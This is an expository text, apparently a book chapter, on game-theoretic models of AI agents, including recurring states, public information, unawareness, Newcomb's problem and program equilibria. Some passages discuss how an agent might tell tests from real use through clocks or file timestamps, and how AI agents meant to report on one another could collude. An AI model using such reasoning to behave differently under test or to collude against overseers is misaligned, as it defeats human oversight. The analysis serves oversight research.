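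The time needed to compute the proofs grows quickly with the number of information sets and the degree of the polynomials. At degree 4, the program took 0.02 seconds for two information sets, 3.7 seconds for six and about 44 minutes for nine. With only two information sets, raising the degree from 4 to 16 increased the time to 28 minutes. Some problems in the 2026 benchmark have hundreds of information sets.

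## What does a game tree leave out, and which models supply it?

Representing a large problem as a tree makes it harder to solve. Each node stands for a whole history, so a situation that an agent can reach in a thousand ways appears a thousand times. A tree also omits facts that can matter for AI agents, such as what a player knows when it is not its turn and what time it is when it moves.

### Situations that recur

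Suppose a coding agent has 20 steps to get a broken program working. At each step it tries one of ten repairs. Each attempt lowers the payoff by 1, and a working program adds 10 and ends the run. The best repair works half the time, however often it has failed before. The tree has $10^{20}$ paths even if we count only the runs in which every attempt fails.

Yet the agent always faces the same situation, apart from the number of steps left. If $V_k$ is the value of a broken program with $k$ steps left, then $V_0 = 0$ and

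$$V_k = -1 + \tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 V_{k-1}.$$

This gives 4, 6 and 7 for one, two and three steps, and almost 8 for twenty. The agent compares ten repairs at each of the twenty steps, which takes 200 evaluations instead of one for each of the $10^{20}$ paths.

A model of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ for each step. The next state depends on the present state and action but not on how the agent got there. Backward induction then needs only one calculation per state and step:

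$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big].$$

The state in an MDP must include everything about the past that still affects later outcomes or payoffs. If a repair that fails once will always fail, the state must include which repairs the agent has tried. That gives 1,024 combinations, which is still very few, because the order of the attempts doesn't matter. An MDP adds up rewards step by step, so if a human cares whether the agent ever opened a private file, the state must also record whether it did. If every detail of the past matters, the state is the whole history and the model is a tree again.

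In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state but receives an observation that depends on it. With the code test that misses one bug in five, the agent's belief that the code has a bug is 7.9% after one pass and 1.7% after two, if the test's errors are independent. In a tree, every sequence of actions and observations has its own information set. A POMDP planner can treat two sequences as one if they lead to the same belief.

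Stochastic games extend the MDP to several players, whose actions jointly determine the next state. In a partially observed stochastic game, each player gets its own observations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy in such a game as a rule that maps a player's history of actions and observations to action probabilities. If all players share one reward, the model is a decentralised POMDP, which suits several copies of a program working on the same job with different inputs.

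Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, prove that any such game can be unrolled into a tree with perfect recall. The tree no longer records which histories end in the same state. They also prove that a tree with perfect recall can be converted back into such a game if its nodes can be assigned times that increase along each path and are the same throughout each information set.

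The converse leaves out forgetful players. Kovařík and colleagues consider this a minor loss, because nobody can make a human opponent forget. But a program's memory is easy to wipe. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) describes how people compare two poker programs by having them play a series of hands, wiping their memories, and having them play the same hands again with the roles reversed. When humans play a program, organisers reduce luck in the same way by using two people in separate rooms, each against a copy of the program.

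State models can include forgetting as a restriction on the agent's policy, although Tewolde and colleagues note that most work with them assumes perfect recall. For example, the absentminded driver is an agent in a model with two states that look identical to it, and its policy may depend only on what it sees now. Researchers often train policies with this restriction. The restriction does no harm if there is no opponent and the agent can see the full state, including the time left, but it can do harm when there are several players. According to *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023), some infinitely long stochastic games have no Nash equilibrium if every player must use the same rule at every step, but do have one if the rules can change over time.

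### What players know between moves

The standard definition gives a player information sets only at the nodes where it moves. Suppose an agent decides on Tuesday whether to restart a faulty server. A report on the cause arrives on Wednesday, and on Thursday a human who has read it decides whether to replace the server. The agent never moves again, so the tree is the same whether or not the agent gets a copy of the report. The tree would also be the same if the human had received the report on Monday and kept it to herself.

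These differences don't affect the equilibria of this game, but they matter for programs that solve one part of a game during play, as Libratus did. Such a program can safely ignore situations that play has ruled out only if the other players can rule them out too, and all the players know this about one another. Public information makes this easy to establish because every player can see that everyone receives it, as with a card placed face up. Kovařík and colleagues contrast this with a traveller whose friend would gladly collect him from the airport. Each may know what the other wants, but the traveller should probably take a taxi unless they have discussed it.

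The factored-observation stochastic game keeps track of public information. After every step, each player receives a private observation and a public one, even if it didn't act. In poker, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, the private observations contain a player's own cards, and the public ones contain the shared cards and the bets. Suppose each of two AI agents privately receives one of ten jobs, and a shared log shows which of five modules has failed. There are 500 combinations, but after reading the log, each agent can restrict its reasoning to 100 of them and knows that the other will do the same.

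A standard tree doesn't always determine which information is public, because two games can have the same tree but different public information. Kovařík and colleagues tried the best existing method for reconstructing public information on a hand of limit hold'em. It produced five public states instead of the expected twelve, and the five didn't match the betting rounds.

The model also distinguishes between receiving a reward and observing it. In the Off-Switch Game, the agent's payoff is the action's value to the human, which only the human knows. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an agent that can't observe its rewards has no incentive to avoid bad news or to tamper with the reward signal.

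### What depends on what

A multi-agent influence diagram has one point for each variable, whereas a tree has one for each history. An arrow into a chance variable or a payoff shows what it depends on. An arrow into a decision shows what the player sees when making it. The approval game has three variables besides the payoffs:

```
Change ────────→ Agent ────────→ Human
(safe/harmful)   (submit/drop)   (approve/review)
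```

All three also have arrows to both players' payoffs. There is no arrow from the change to the human because she can't see whether it is safe. (The diagram gives her a decision even when the agent drops the change, though it then has no effect.)

Such diagrams can be far smaller than trees. A full joint probability table for 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million entries, but 80 numbers are enough if each fact depends directly on at most two others.

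The diagrams also show which decisions have to be solved together. In the main example from Fox and colleagues, an autonomous taxi sees whether it has met its quota of journeys and decides whether to offer Alice a discount. Alice sees the price but not the quota, and accepts or declines. If she declines and the taxi is below its quota, it pays a penalty.

This game's tree closely resembles the approval game's. In both, chance moves first, then a player who sees the result, then a player who doesn't. But Alice cares only about the price, so her best response to each price doesn't depend on how the taxi chooses prices, and we can work out her strategy first and then the taxi's. In the approval game, each player's best strategy depends on the other's, so we have to solve for both at once.

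To show this, Fox and colleagues use a mechanised graph, which adds a point for each decision rule. An arrow runs from one rule to another if the first can affect which choice of the second is best. The taxi game has one such arrow, from Alice's rule to the taxi's, and the approval game has arrows in both directions. If the arrows between rules form no cycle, the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A program can check this condition in polynomial time.

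Imperfect recall appears in two forms. Suppose two sessions of an agent each pick a file format without seeing the other's choice. The ordinary diagram has two decisions with no arrow between them. If the designers can give each session its own rule, the mechanised graph has two rules, and Fox and colleagues call the agent forgetful. If the sessions run the same program and neither can tell whether it is first, the mechanised graph has one rule with arrows to both decisions, and the agent is absentminded. A random number that both sessions can read would be another point with arrows to both decisions.

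Some forgetting is harmless. An agent that forgets one support ticket before handling an unrelated one lacks perfect recall, but its best rule for each ticket doesn't depend on its rule for the other. An equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists if no player has rules that depend on each other in a cycle. Without that condition, even determining whether one exists can take time exponential in the size of the diagram, so a game with a compact diagram can still be hard to solve.

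The diagrams can also show when a message arrives, which can determine whether it is useful. In another of Fox and colleagues' examples, an applicant is equally likely to be hardworking or lazy and can send an employer one of two signals. The employer gets 10 for hiring a hardworking applicant, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. If a mediator tells the applicant at the start which signal to send as each type, a lazy applicant can copy a hardworking one, and the employer never hires. If the mediator instead picks a signal at random and reveals it only to a hardworking applicant, once the type is settled, a lazy applicant has to guess and is right half the time. An applicant who sends the right signal is then hardworking with probability 2/3, so hiring is worth 6.67 on average and the employer hires.

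### Trees that fit no clock

A tree specifies the order of moves on each path but not their times. Usually this doesn't matter. For example, if a human checks on an agent after it has run somewhere between one and ten commands, her information set has nodes at ten different depths, but she can still check at a fixed time that is late enough for all ten. Kovařík and colleagues show that one can redraw any tree with such a schedule, by adding dummy chance moves, so that all the nodes in an information set are at the same depth. The added moves at most roughly square the size of the tree.

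Some trees have no such schedule. In an example from Jakobsen and colleagues, a coin toss decides which of two agents goes first. An operator then asks each agent in turn whether it went first and pays 1 for a correct answer. Each agent has one information set with two nodes and has perfect recall because it moves only once. In the tree, an agent can be right only half the time.

Suppose the agents have clocks. If the operator asks one at noon and the other at one o'clock, an agent that knows the schedule always knows the answer. No fixed schedule avoids this, because each agent's time would have to stay the same whichever way the coin landed, but the coin decides which agent is asked first. The operator could ask both at once, unless the second question is asked only if the first answer was correct.

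A random schedule almost always hides the order from the agents. The operator picks an hour from 1 to 100 at random, asks one agent at that hour, and asks the other an hour later. Only a question at hour 1 or hour 101 reveals the order. There is a 98% chance that neither agent learns the order, and an agent's chance of answering correctly rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

To test whether a tree has an exact schedule, one merges each information set into a single point and looks for a cycle. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that a schedule exists exactly when there is none. They also prove that every tree has an approximate random schedule, but the time it takes can be absurd. If $\varepsilon$ measures how much the timing may reveal, some trees need at least

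$$2^{2^{2^{1/\varepsilon}}}$$

units of time for small $\varepsilon$, and others need even taller towers of powers.

The tree for an agent that can't tell a test from real use also fails this check, because both nodes are in one information set and merging them produces a point with an arrow to itself. An agent that can read a clock and knows its release date can tell a test from real use.

Jakobsen and colleagues argue that a tree with no schedule can't model any real situation. This is convincing for people, who can't help noticing time pass, but less so for a program, which an operator can run without a clock and reset between tasks. The operator would also have to remove indirect clues to the date, such as file timestamps and the version numbers of other software.

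### Options that a player hasn't thought of

Standard game theory assumes that every player knows every action anyone could take. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops this assumption. In this adaptation of its first example, a human can do a task herself or delegate it to an agent, which can use an old method or a new one. The human's payoff is listed first.

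```
Human
├─ do it herself ─── (1, 1)
└─ delegate ──────── Agent
     ├─ old method ─── (0, 2)
     └─ new method ─── (2, 3)
```

In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the human delegates and the agent uses the new method. But if she has never heard of the new method, she can't consider that strategy, so she expects the agent to use the old one and does the task herself. She would delegate if she knew the agent's strategy.

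Halpern and Rêgo therefore use several trees, one for the modeller and one for each game that some player might believe it is in. A player has a separate strategy for each tree it might believe is the real one. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best response within its own tree. Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists. The trees can also represent a player's doubts about what others know. If the human knows the new method but assigns probability $p$ to the agent being unaware of it, delegating is worth $2(1-p)$ to her, so she delegates if $p$ is below 1/2.

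*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows why being unaware of the new method differs from giving it probability zero in a single tree. In one of its examples, which fits AI oversight well, a human must decide whether to continue or stop a process. An agent sees whether the process has a fault and can send her only the word "continue" or "stop". A wrong decision lowers each player's payoff by 1, and a false message lowers the agent's by another 10.

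Suppose the agent sends "stop". If she has considered the fault but given it probability zero, she can make sense of the message only by concluding that there is a fault after all, so she stops. If she has never conceived of such a fault, she knows of no situation in which "stop" would be right, so she concludes that the agent has behaved irrationally and continues. She could also invent a wrong explanation, such as that the agent's interests are opposed to hers, and continue for that reason.

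Heifetz and colleagues also use a collection of trees, some containing more than others. A player's information set at a node in a fuller tree can lie in a smaller tree. An information set then determines which trees a player is aware of as well as which nodes she considers possible (Schipper, 2023, *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness*).

Heifetz and colleagues doubt that equilibrium makes sense in such games. An equilibrium can describe an agreement or a habit that players have learned, but nobody has either for a situation they hadn't imagined. Heifetz and colleagues instead assume that a player tries to explain the others' earlier moves as rational and predicts their next moves from that explanation.

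Unawareness also prevents a player from choosing at random among complete plans before play if some of those plans contain actions she hasn't thought of. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, prove that perfect recall still allows behavioural strategies to replace mixed ones, but only if players don't invent false memories to explain how they reached their present position. With unawareness, behavioural strategies may also be able to replace mixed ones without perfect recall, which Kuhn's original theorem rules out.

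People often suspect that they have missed something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", a branch that stands for an unknown action and ends in an estimated payoff. They compare it to a chess program, which looks a set number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of the position. Suppose the human expects a payoff of 2 from delegating but thinks that with probability $u$ the agent will do something unforeseen, which she values at −10. Delegating is then worth $2 - 12u$, so if doing the task herself is worth 1, she should do it herself when $u$ is above 1/12. However, she has to guess both $u$ and the −10 payoff.

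Agents that act through language make this problem worse. A model that chooses among 100,000 word fragments can write $10^{100}$ different 20-fragment messages. A modeller can group these into types such as "submit" and "drop", but *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) warns that fitting deception, persuasion and framing into game-theoretic models often requires oversimplified assumptions. A reader can also learn from a message about an action she hadn't considered, which changes the tree she thinks she is in.

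Models of unawareness describe a player who has overlooked something in the modeller's tree, so they can't represent this effect when the modeller has overlooked the action.

### Who draws the tree?

In most studies, researchers draw the tree by hand. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) uses language models to build it from written descriptions. The language model first identifies the information sets that contain more than one node. It then writes a program that builds the whole tree in Gambit, a software package that can compute equilibria. If the program fails to run, the language model receives the error message and can try again up to three times.

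Deng and colleagues tested this on 18 games, with five attempts at each, and checked the trees by hand. GPT-4o, the best of the three OpenAI models they tested, got every game right at least once. The table shows how many games it got right with and without the first stage:

| | Perfect information (7 games) | Imperfect information (11 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Without first stage, right at least once | 7 | 2 |
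| With first stage, right at least once | 7 | 11 |
| With first stage, right all five times | 7 | 4 |

Information sets were therefore the main difficulty. Even with the first stage, GPT-4o drew the absentminded driver's tree correctly in only two of five attempts. It did no better on Kuhn poker, the largest game in the set, with just 25 decision nodes. On 112 other descriptions, nearly all of games with two players and two actions each, the method produced 102 correct trees on the first attempt and the other ten on the second. All three language models are now several generations old, so current ones would probably do better.

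Later projects have language models write a program that plays the game, so nobody has to list the whole tree. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) reports that such programs predict the next position correctly for 100% of test positions in Connect Four and in altered versions of chess and tic-tac-toe, and for 99.93% in backgammon. If errors are independent, the backgammon figure implies at least one mistake in about 3% of 50-move games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) builds 360 games from rules on Wikipedia, 166 of them with imperfect information.

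These projects start from game descriptions, most of which state who can do what. An AI agent working in a company has no such rulebook, so somebody has to decide which actions and payoffs to include. Deng and colleagues mention one attempt to go further, in which a language model reads a story and adds choices the characters could have made but didn't, though there is no single correct tree to check the result against.

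A mistake in an information set is also easy to miss. Suppose a program encodes the approval game correctly except that it puts the human's two nodes in separate sets. The program would run without an error message, but the human could now see which changes are harmful. The agent would then submit only safe ones, and her value would come out as 0.75 instead of the correct 5/12.

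## Can a game tree describe an agent whose choice is predicted?

In a game tree, chance probabilities must not depend on anyone's strategy. This rule is hard to keep if someone can read an AI agent's code or run a copy of it, because they can then set up the agent's situation based on what it will do.

### Newcomb's problem as two trees

The standard example of a predicted choice is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is very accurate.

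A modeller who treats the prediction as a chance event gets the fixed-prediction tree:

```
Chance
├─ predicts one box (q) ────── Agent, set N
│    ├─ one box ───── 1,000,000
│    └─ two boxes ─── 1,001,000
└─ predicts two boxes (1−q) ── Agent, set N
     ├─ one box ───── 0
     └─ two boxes ─── 1,000
```

If the agent takes one box with probability $x$, its expected payoff is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000(1-x).$$

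Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever $q$ is.

But suppose the predictor makes her prediction by running a copy of the agent on the same problem and watching what it takes. If the copy receives exactly the same input as the real agent, both decisions belong to one information set. This gives the simulation tree:

```
Simulated run (Agent, set N)
├─ one box ──── Real choice (Agent, set N)
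│    ├─ one box ───── 1,000,000
│    └─ two boxes ─── 1,001,000
└─ two boxes ── Real choice (Agent, set N)
     ├─ one box ───── 0
     └─ two boxes ─── 1,000
```

The agent is now absentminded, since every path passes through N twice. Its expected payoff is

$$U(x) = 1{,}000{,}000x^2 + 1{,}001{,}000x(1-x) + 1{,}000(1-x)^2 = 1{,}000{,}000x + 1{,}000(1-x).$$

The derivative is 999,000 for every $x$, so the best plan is to take one box for certain.

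The CDT test, in which the agent considers changing only its present action, gives the same answer. Every path visits N exactly twice, so the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the real agent, whether it counts visits or paths. Taking one box raises the final payoff by $1,000,000 if it is the copy and lowers it by $1,000 if it is the real agent, for an average gain of $499,500. The agent should take one box whenever it thinks its chance of being the copy is greater than 1 in 1,001.

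### What the copy has to be like

The simulation tree treats the two runs as one player with one payoff, so the copy must value the money that the real agent gets. If the copy valued only the money in its own simulated boxes, it would have no reason to help the real agent, and the modeller would have to draw it as a separate player.

The copy also has to be unable to tell that it is a copy. Otherwise N splits into two information sets, and the best plan is to take one box in the simulation and both in reality, for $1,001,000. A developer has the same problem when an agent recognises her tests. The predictor would be wrong every time about an agent that followed this plan, so the assumption that the predictor is very accurate already rules out such an agent.

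She doesn't have to be very accurate for the argument to work, however. Suppose she runs the copy with probability $r$ and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. The expected payoff becomes

$$1{,}000{,}000\left(rx + \tfrac{1-r}{2}\right) + 1{,}000(1-x),$$

and one box is best if $r$ is above 1/1,000. The predictor then needs to be right only slightly more than 50.05% of the time.

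### Predictors that don't run a copy

A predictor might instead analyse the agent's code or look up what similar agents have done. No copy then makes a decision, so the simulation tree contains a decision that never takes place. The most direct alternative is a chance node whose probabilities depend on the agent's strategy. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the predictor fills the box, then

$$U(x) = 1{,}000{,}000 f(x) + 1{,}000(1-x), \qquad U'(x) = 1{,}000{,}000 f'(x) - 1{,}000.$$

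With $f(x) = x$, this is the same payoff as in the simulation tree. But several standard results depend on fixed chance probabilities.

When the agent's choice is predicted, the best plan no longer always passes the CDT test. In Newcomb's problem, the test rejects the best plan, which is to take one box, and accepts taking both. The test considers only what happens after the agent's own decision nodes, so it gives the expected payoff a slope of −1,000 in the probability of taking one box, when the true slope is 999,000. Backward induction also fails, because it fixes the agent's choice at the boxes before considering how that choice affects the prediction.

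There may be no best plan. If the predictor fills the box only when $x$ is above 1/2, the agent's payoff approaches $1,000,500 as $x$ falls toward 1/2, but never reaches that amount.

A lone agent with perfect recall may also need to randomise, as in the Death in Damascus problem. Death will come tomorrow to either Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen the city where he predicts the agent will be. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If Death knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee how a coin will land, the agent's best plan is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5 on average, while going to either city for certain is worth 0. Kuhn's theorem can fail too, because randomising in advance doesn't help if the agent draws its plan before Death chooses and Death can read the plan.

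Ordinary trees can still approximate the payoffs from any predictor whose response changes continuously with the agent's probabilities. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability $f(x)$ when the agent takes one box with probability $x$. In the tree, $n$ simulated runs of the agent replace the predictor, and the box is filled with probability $f(k/n)$, where $k$ is the number of runs in which the agent takes one box. As $n$ grows, the probability of a full box approaches $f(x)$ for every $x$. All the chance probabilities in this tree are fixed, but it gives the agent $n$ decisions that it never makes, and these lead the CDT test to favour one box.

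Another way to keep the chance probabilities fixed is to start the tree earlier, when a designer chooses the agent's program. Each program leads to its own chance node, where the predictor fills the box with a fixed probability, and the program then acts. The designer should choose a program that takes one box. This tree describes the designer's decision well, but the agent has no decision to make when it faces the boxes.

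### The case for each tree

Causal decision theorists defend the fixed-prediction tree because the money is already either in the opaque box or not when the agent chooses. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes in either case. Agents that take one box usually leave with more money, but on this view the predictor is rewarding their disposition to take one box, and acting on that disposition after the prediction still costs them $1,000.

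Even a causal theorist would pay, before the prediction, to become an agent that takes one box, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the causal theorist also has a reason to take one box, because the present choice may be the simulated one. The disagreement is only about an agent that knows it is not a copy and that the prediction has already been made.

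Evidential decision theorists reply that the fixed-prediction tree omits the agent's knowledge that its choice is evidence of what was predicted. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes one box should expect $990,000 and an agent that takes both should expect $11,000. The tree can't represent these expectations because it uses the same $q$ for both choices.

A policy-based theorist reaches the same conclusion by judging the whole strategy, including its effect on the prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, mentions a version of this idea in which an agent treats exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control". It doesn't present this as a complete answer, since a predictor's model may resemble the agent without being an exact copy.

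The evidential and policy-based views can disagree. Suppose the predictor looks only at which company built the agent. Nearly all of company A's agents take one box, and nearly all of company B's take both. An agent that doesn't know who built it can treat taking one box as evidence that company A did, and so that the box is full. But changing this agent's program wouldn't change the prediction, so on the policy-based view it should take both boxes. The policy-based test seems right for a designer, because it depends on whether a different program would have led to a different prediction.

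### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

When an agent learns by trial and error, its learning algorithm can have the same effect as choosing a decision theory, though the agent makes no such choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) generalises the Markov decision process so that rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as its actual action.

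Their practical example is an autonomous car. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns the car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The experiment may well show that careful driving is better. But once many cars always drive carefully, people learn to cut them off, and careful driving no longer works as well as it did in the experiment.

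Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the full box is worth 10 and the extra box 5. If the learner takes one box with probability $x$, its average reward is $10x$ when it takes one box and $10x + 5$ when it takes both. Taking both always looks better by 5, so the learner moves towards it and ends up with 5, when it could have had 10 by always taking one box.

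They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. The fixed-prediction tree imposes the same standard because it compares actions while holding the prediction constant.

The learner may also never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate can't do that, so it keeps switching between the cities. In the experiments on a variant of this problem, learners that randomise more gradually converged if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

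The learner errs in Newcomb's problem because it records only its real choices. If the predictor ran a copy, and the learner also recorded the copy's choices and credited them with the real payoff, taking one box would look better than taking both by $499,500 on average in the original problem. Learners that assign values to whole policies can also avoid the mistake. These results are early and cover only simple algorithms, and Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on the policy.

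Later work has extended both the environments and the agents. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds environments that contain a copy of the agent and run it in hypothetical situations. One environment uses the copy to determine what the agent would do if it had received no rewards in the past. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that their agent finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent chooses the action whose worst-case expected payoff across a set of hypotheses is highest.

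For that result, the agent's hypotheses must allow for the box's contents to depend on its strategy. Without that dependence, the worst case would be $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, so a cautious agent would take both. The implementation is a proof of concept for problems with a single repeated situation and finitely many outcomes.

### Programs that read each other's code

Prediction can also run in both directions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice:

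| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1.

Suppose the players instead submit programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing their own. Choosing a program is an ordinary move in a game tree, and the programs' actions follow from the two choices. The rules therefore include the dependence on strategies, and no chance node has to change.

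The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defecting opponent and gets at most 1. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this is fragile because two versions of CliqueBot with trivially different code would defect against each other.

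FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Let $P$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's code guarantees that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true, and the proof system can verify this. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" can also prove $P$. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. If everything the system proves is true, no program can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it.

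FairBot predicts its opponent by searching for a proof instead of running a copy. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The harder problem is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Analysing code is difficult even for small programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may do better, since *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

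Simulation is often more practical, because a program can run a neural network without understanding it. But two programs that both begin by simulating each other never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, until one of them cooperates immediately. Every earlier program in the chain copies this, so both players always cooperate. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the chain has 20 runs on average. Against this program, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2.

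With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and the number of simulations could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many levels of simulation to run. They prove that the programs can then sustain any achievable payoffs in which every player gets more than the others could limit them to.

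Without shared random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. In one example, three pirates each get 10 gold pieces if they all cooperate. But a program that defects three-quarters of the time gets more than 10.6 on average, however the other two programs punish it. They detect the defection only some of the time, and they can't match their punishment to the occasions when the program defects.

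### Simulating the whole game together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers agents that watch a simulation of their own game together before they act. One simulation isn't enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that have just watched the simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect.

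The simulated agents therefore need to watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device runs another simulation with probability $p$ and otherwise makes the agents act immediately. Every agent cares only about the real outcome and cannot tell whether there are levels above its own. An agent is real with probability $1-p$, whatever simulations it has seen.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect in a simulation. Cooperating is worth 3. An agent that defects gets 5 if it is real, but if it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and the real agents both end up with 1. Defecting is therefore worth

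$$5(1-p) + p = 5 - 4p,$$

so cooperation is an equilibrium if $p$ is at least 1/2. At $p = 0.99$, defecting is worth only 1.04.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with a probability $p$ of continuing after each round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. An ordinary tree with fixed chance probabilities can represent this game. When an agent acts, it knows how many simulations it has watched, so no path passes through the same decision information set twice. The usual disputes about absentminded agents' beliefs therefore don't arise.

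The agents also don't need to agree about Newcomb's problem, since each cooperates because another agent may see its choice and respond. An agent that instead cooperated because a similar opponent would probably make the same choice would generally have to accept the argument for taking one box.

The equivalence also carries over the drawbacks of repeated games. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and an agent may be able to force the other to accept unfair terms. If the maximum number of simulations is known, agents that have watched that many know they are not being simulated, so they defect. Agents one level down can foresee this and also defect, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation at every lower level.

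Cooperation between agents may also be bad for the people overseeing them. Duclaux and colleagues consider safety methods that rely on AI agents to challenge or report one another, where cooperation would be collusion. In their model, each program receives only partial information about the other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the programs could sustain more cooperation when they were given more information. An overseer might therefore want to limit what such agents can learn about each other.

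Whether joint simulation would work in practice depends largely on how much the agents interact with the outside world. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob each want to donate more to a charity if the other does too. They give a third person programs that choose how much to donate, and authorise her to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. The programs' only input is the numbers chosen in earlier simulations, so she can easily make the real run look like a simulated one. If the programs had to make the donations through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, she would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.
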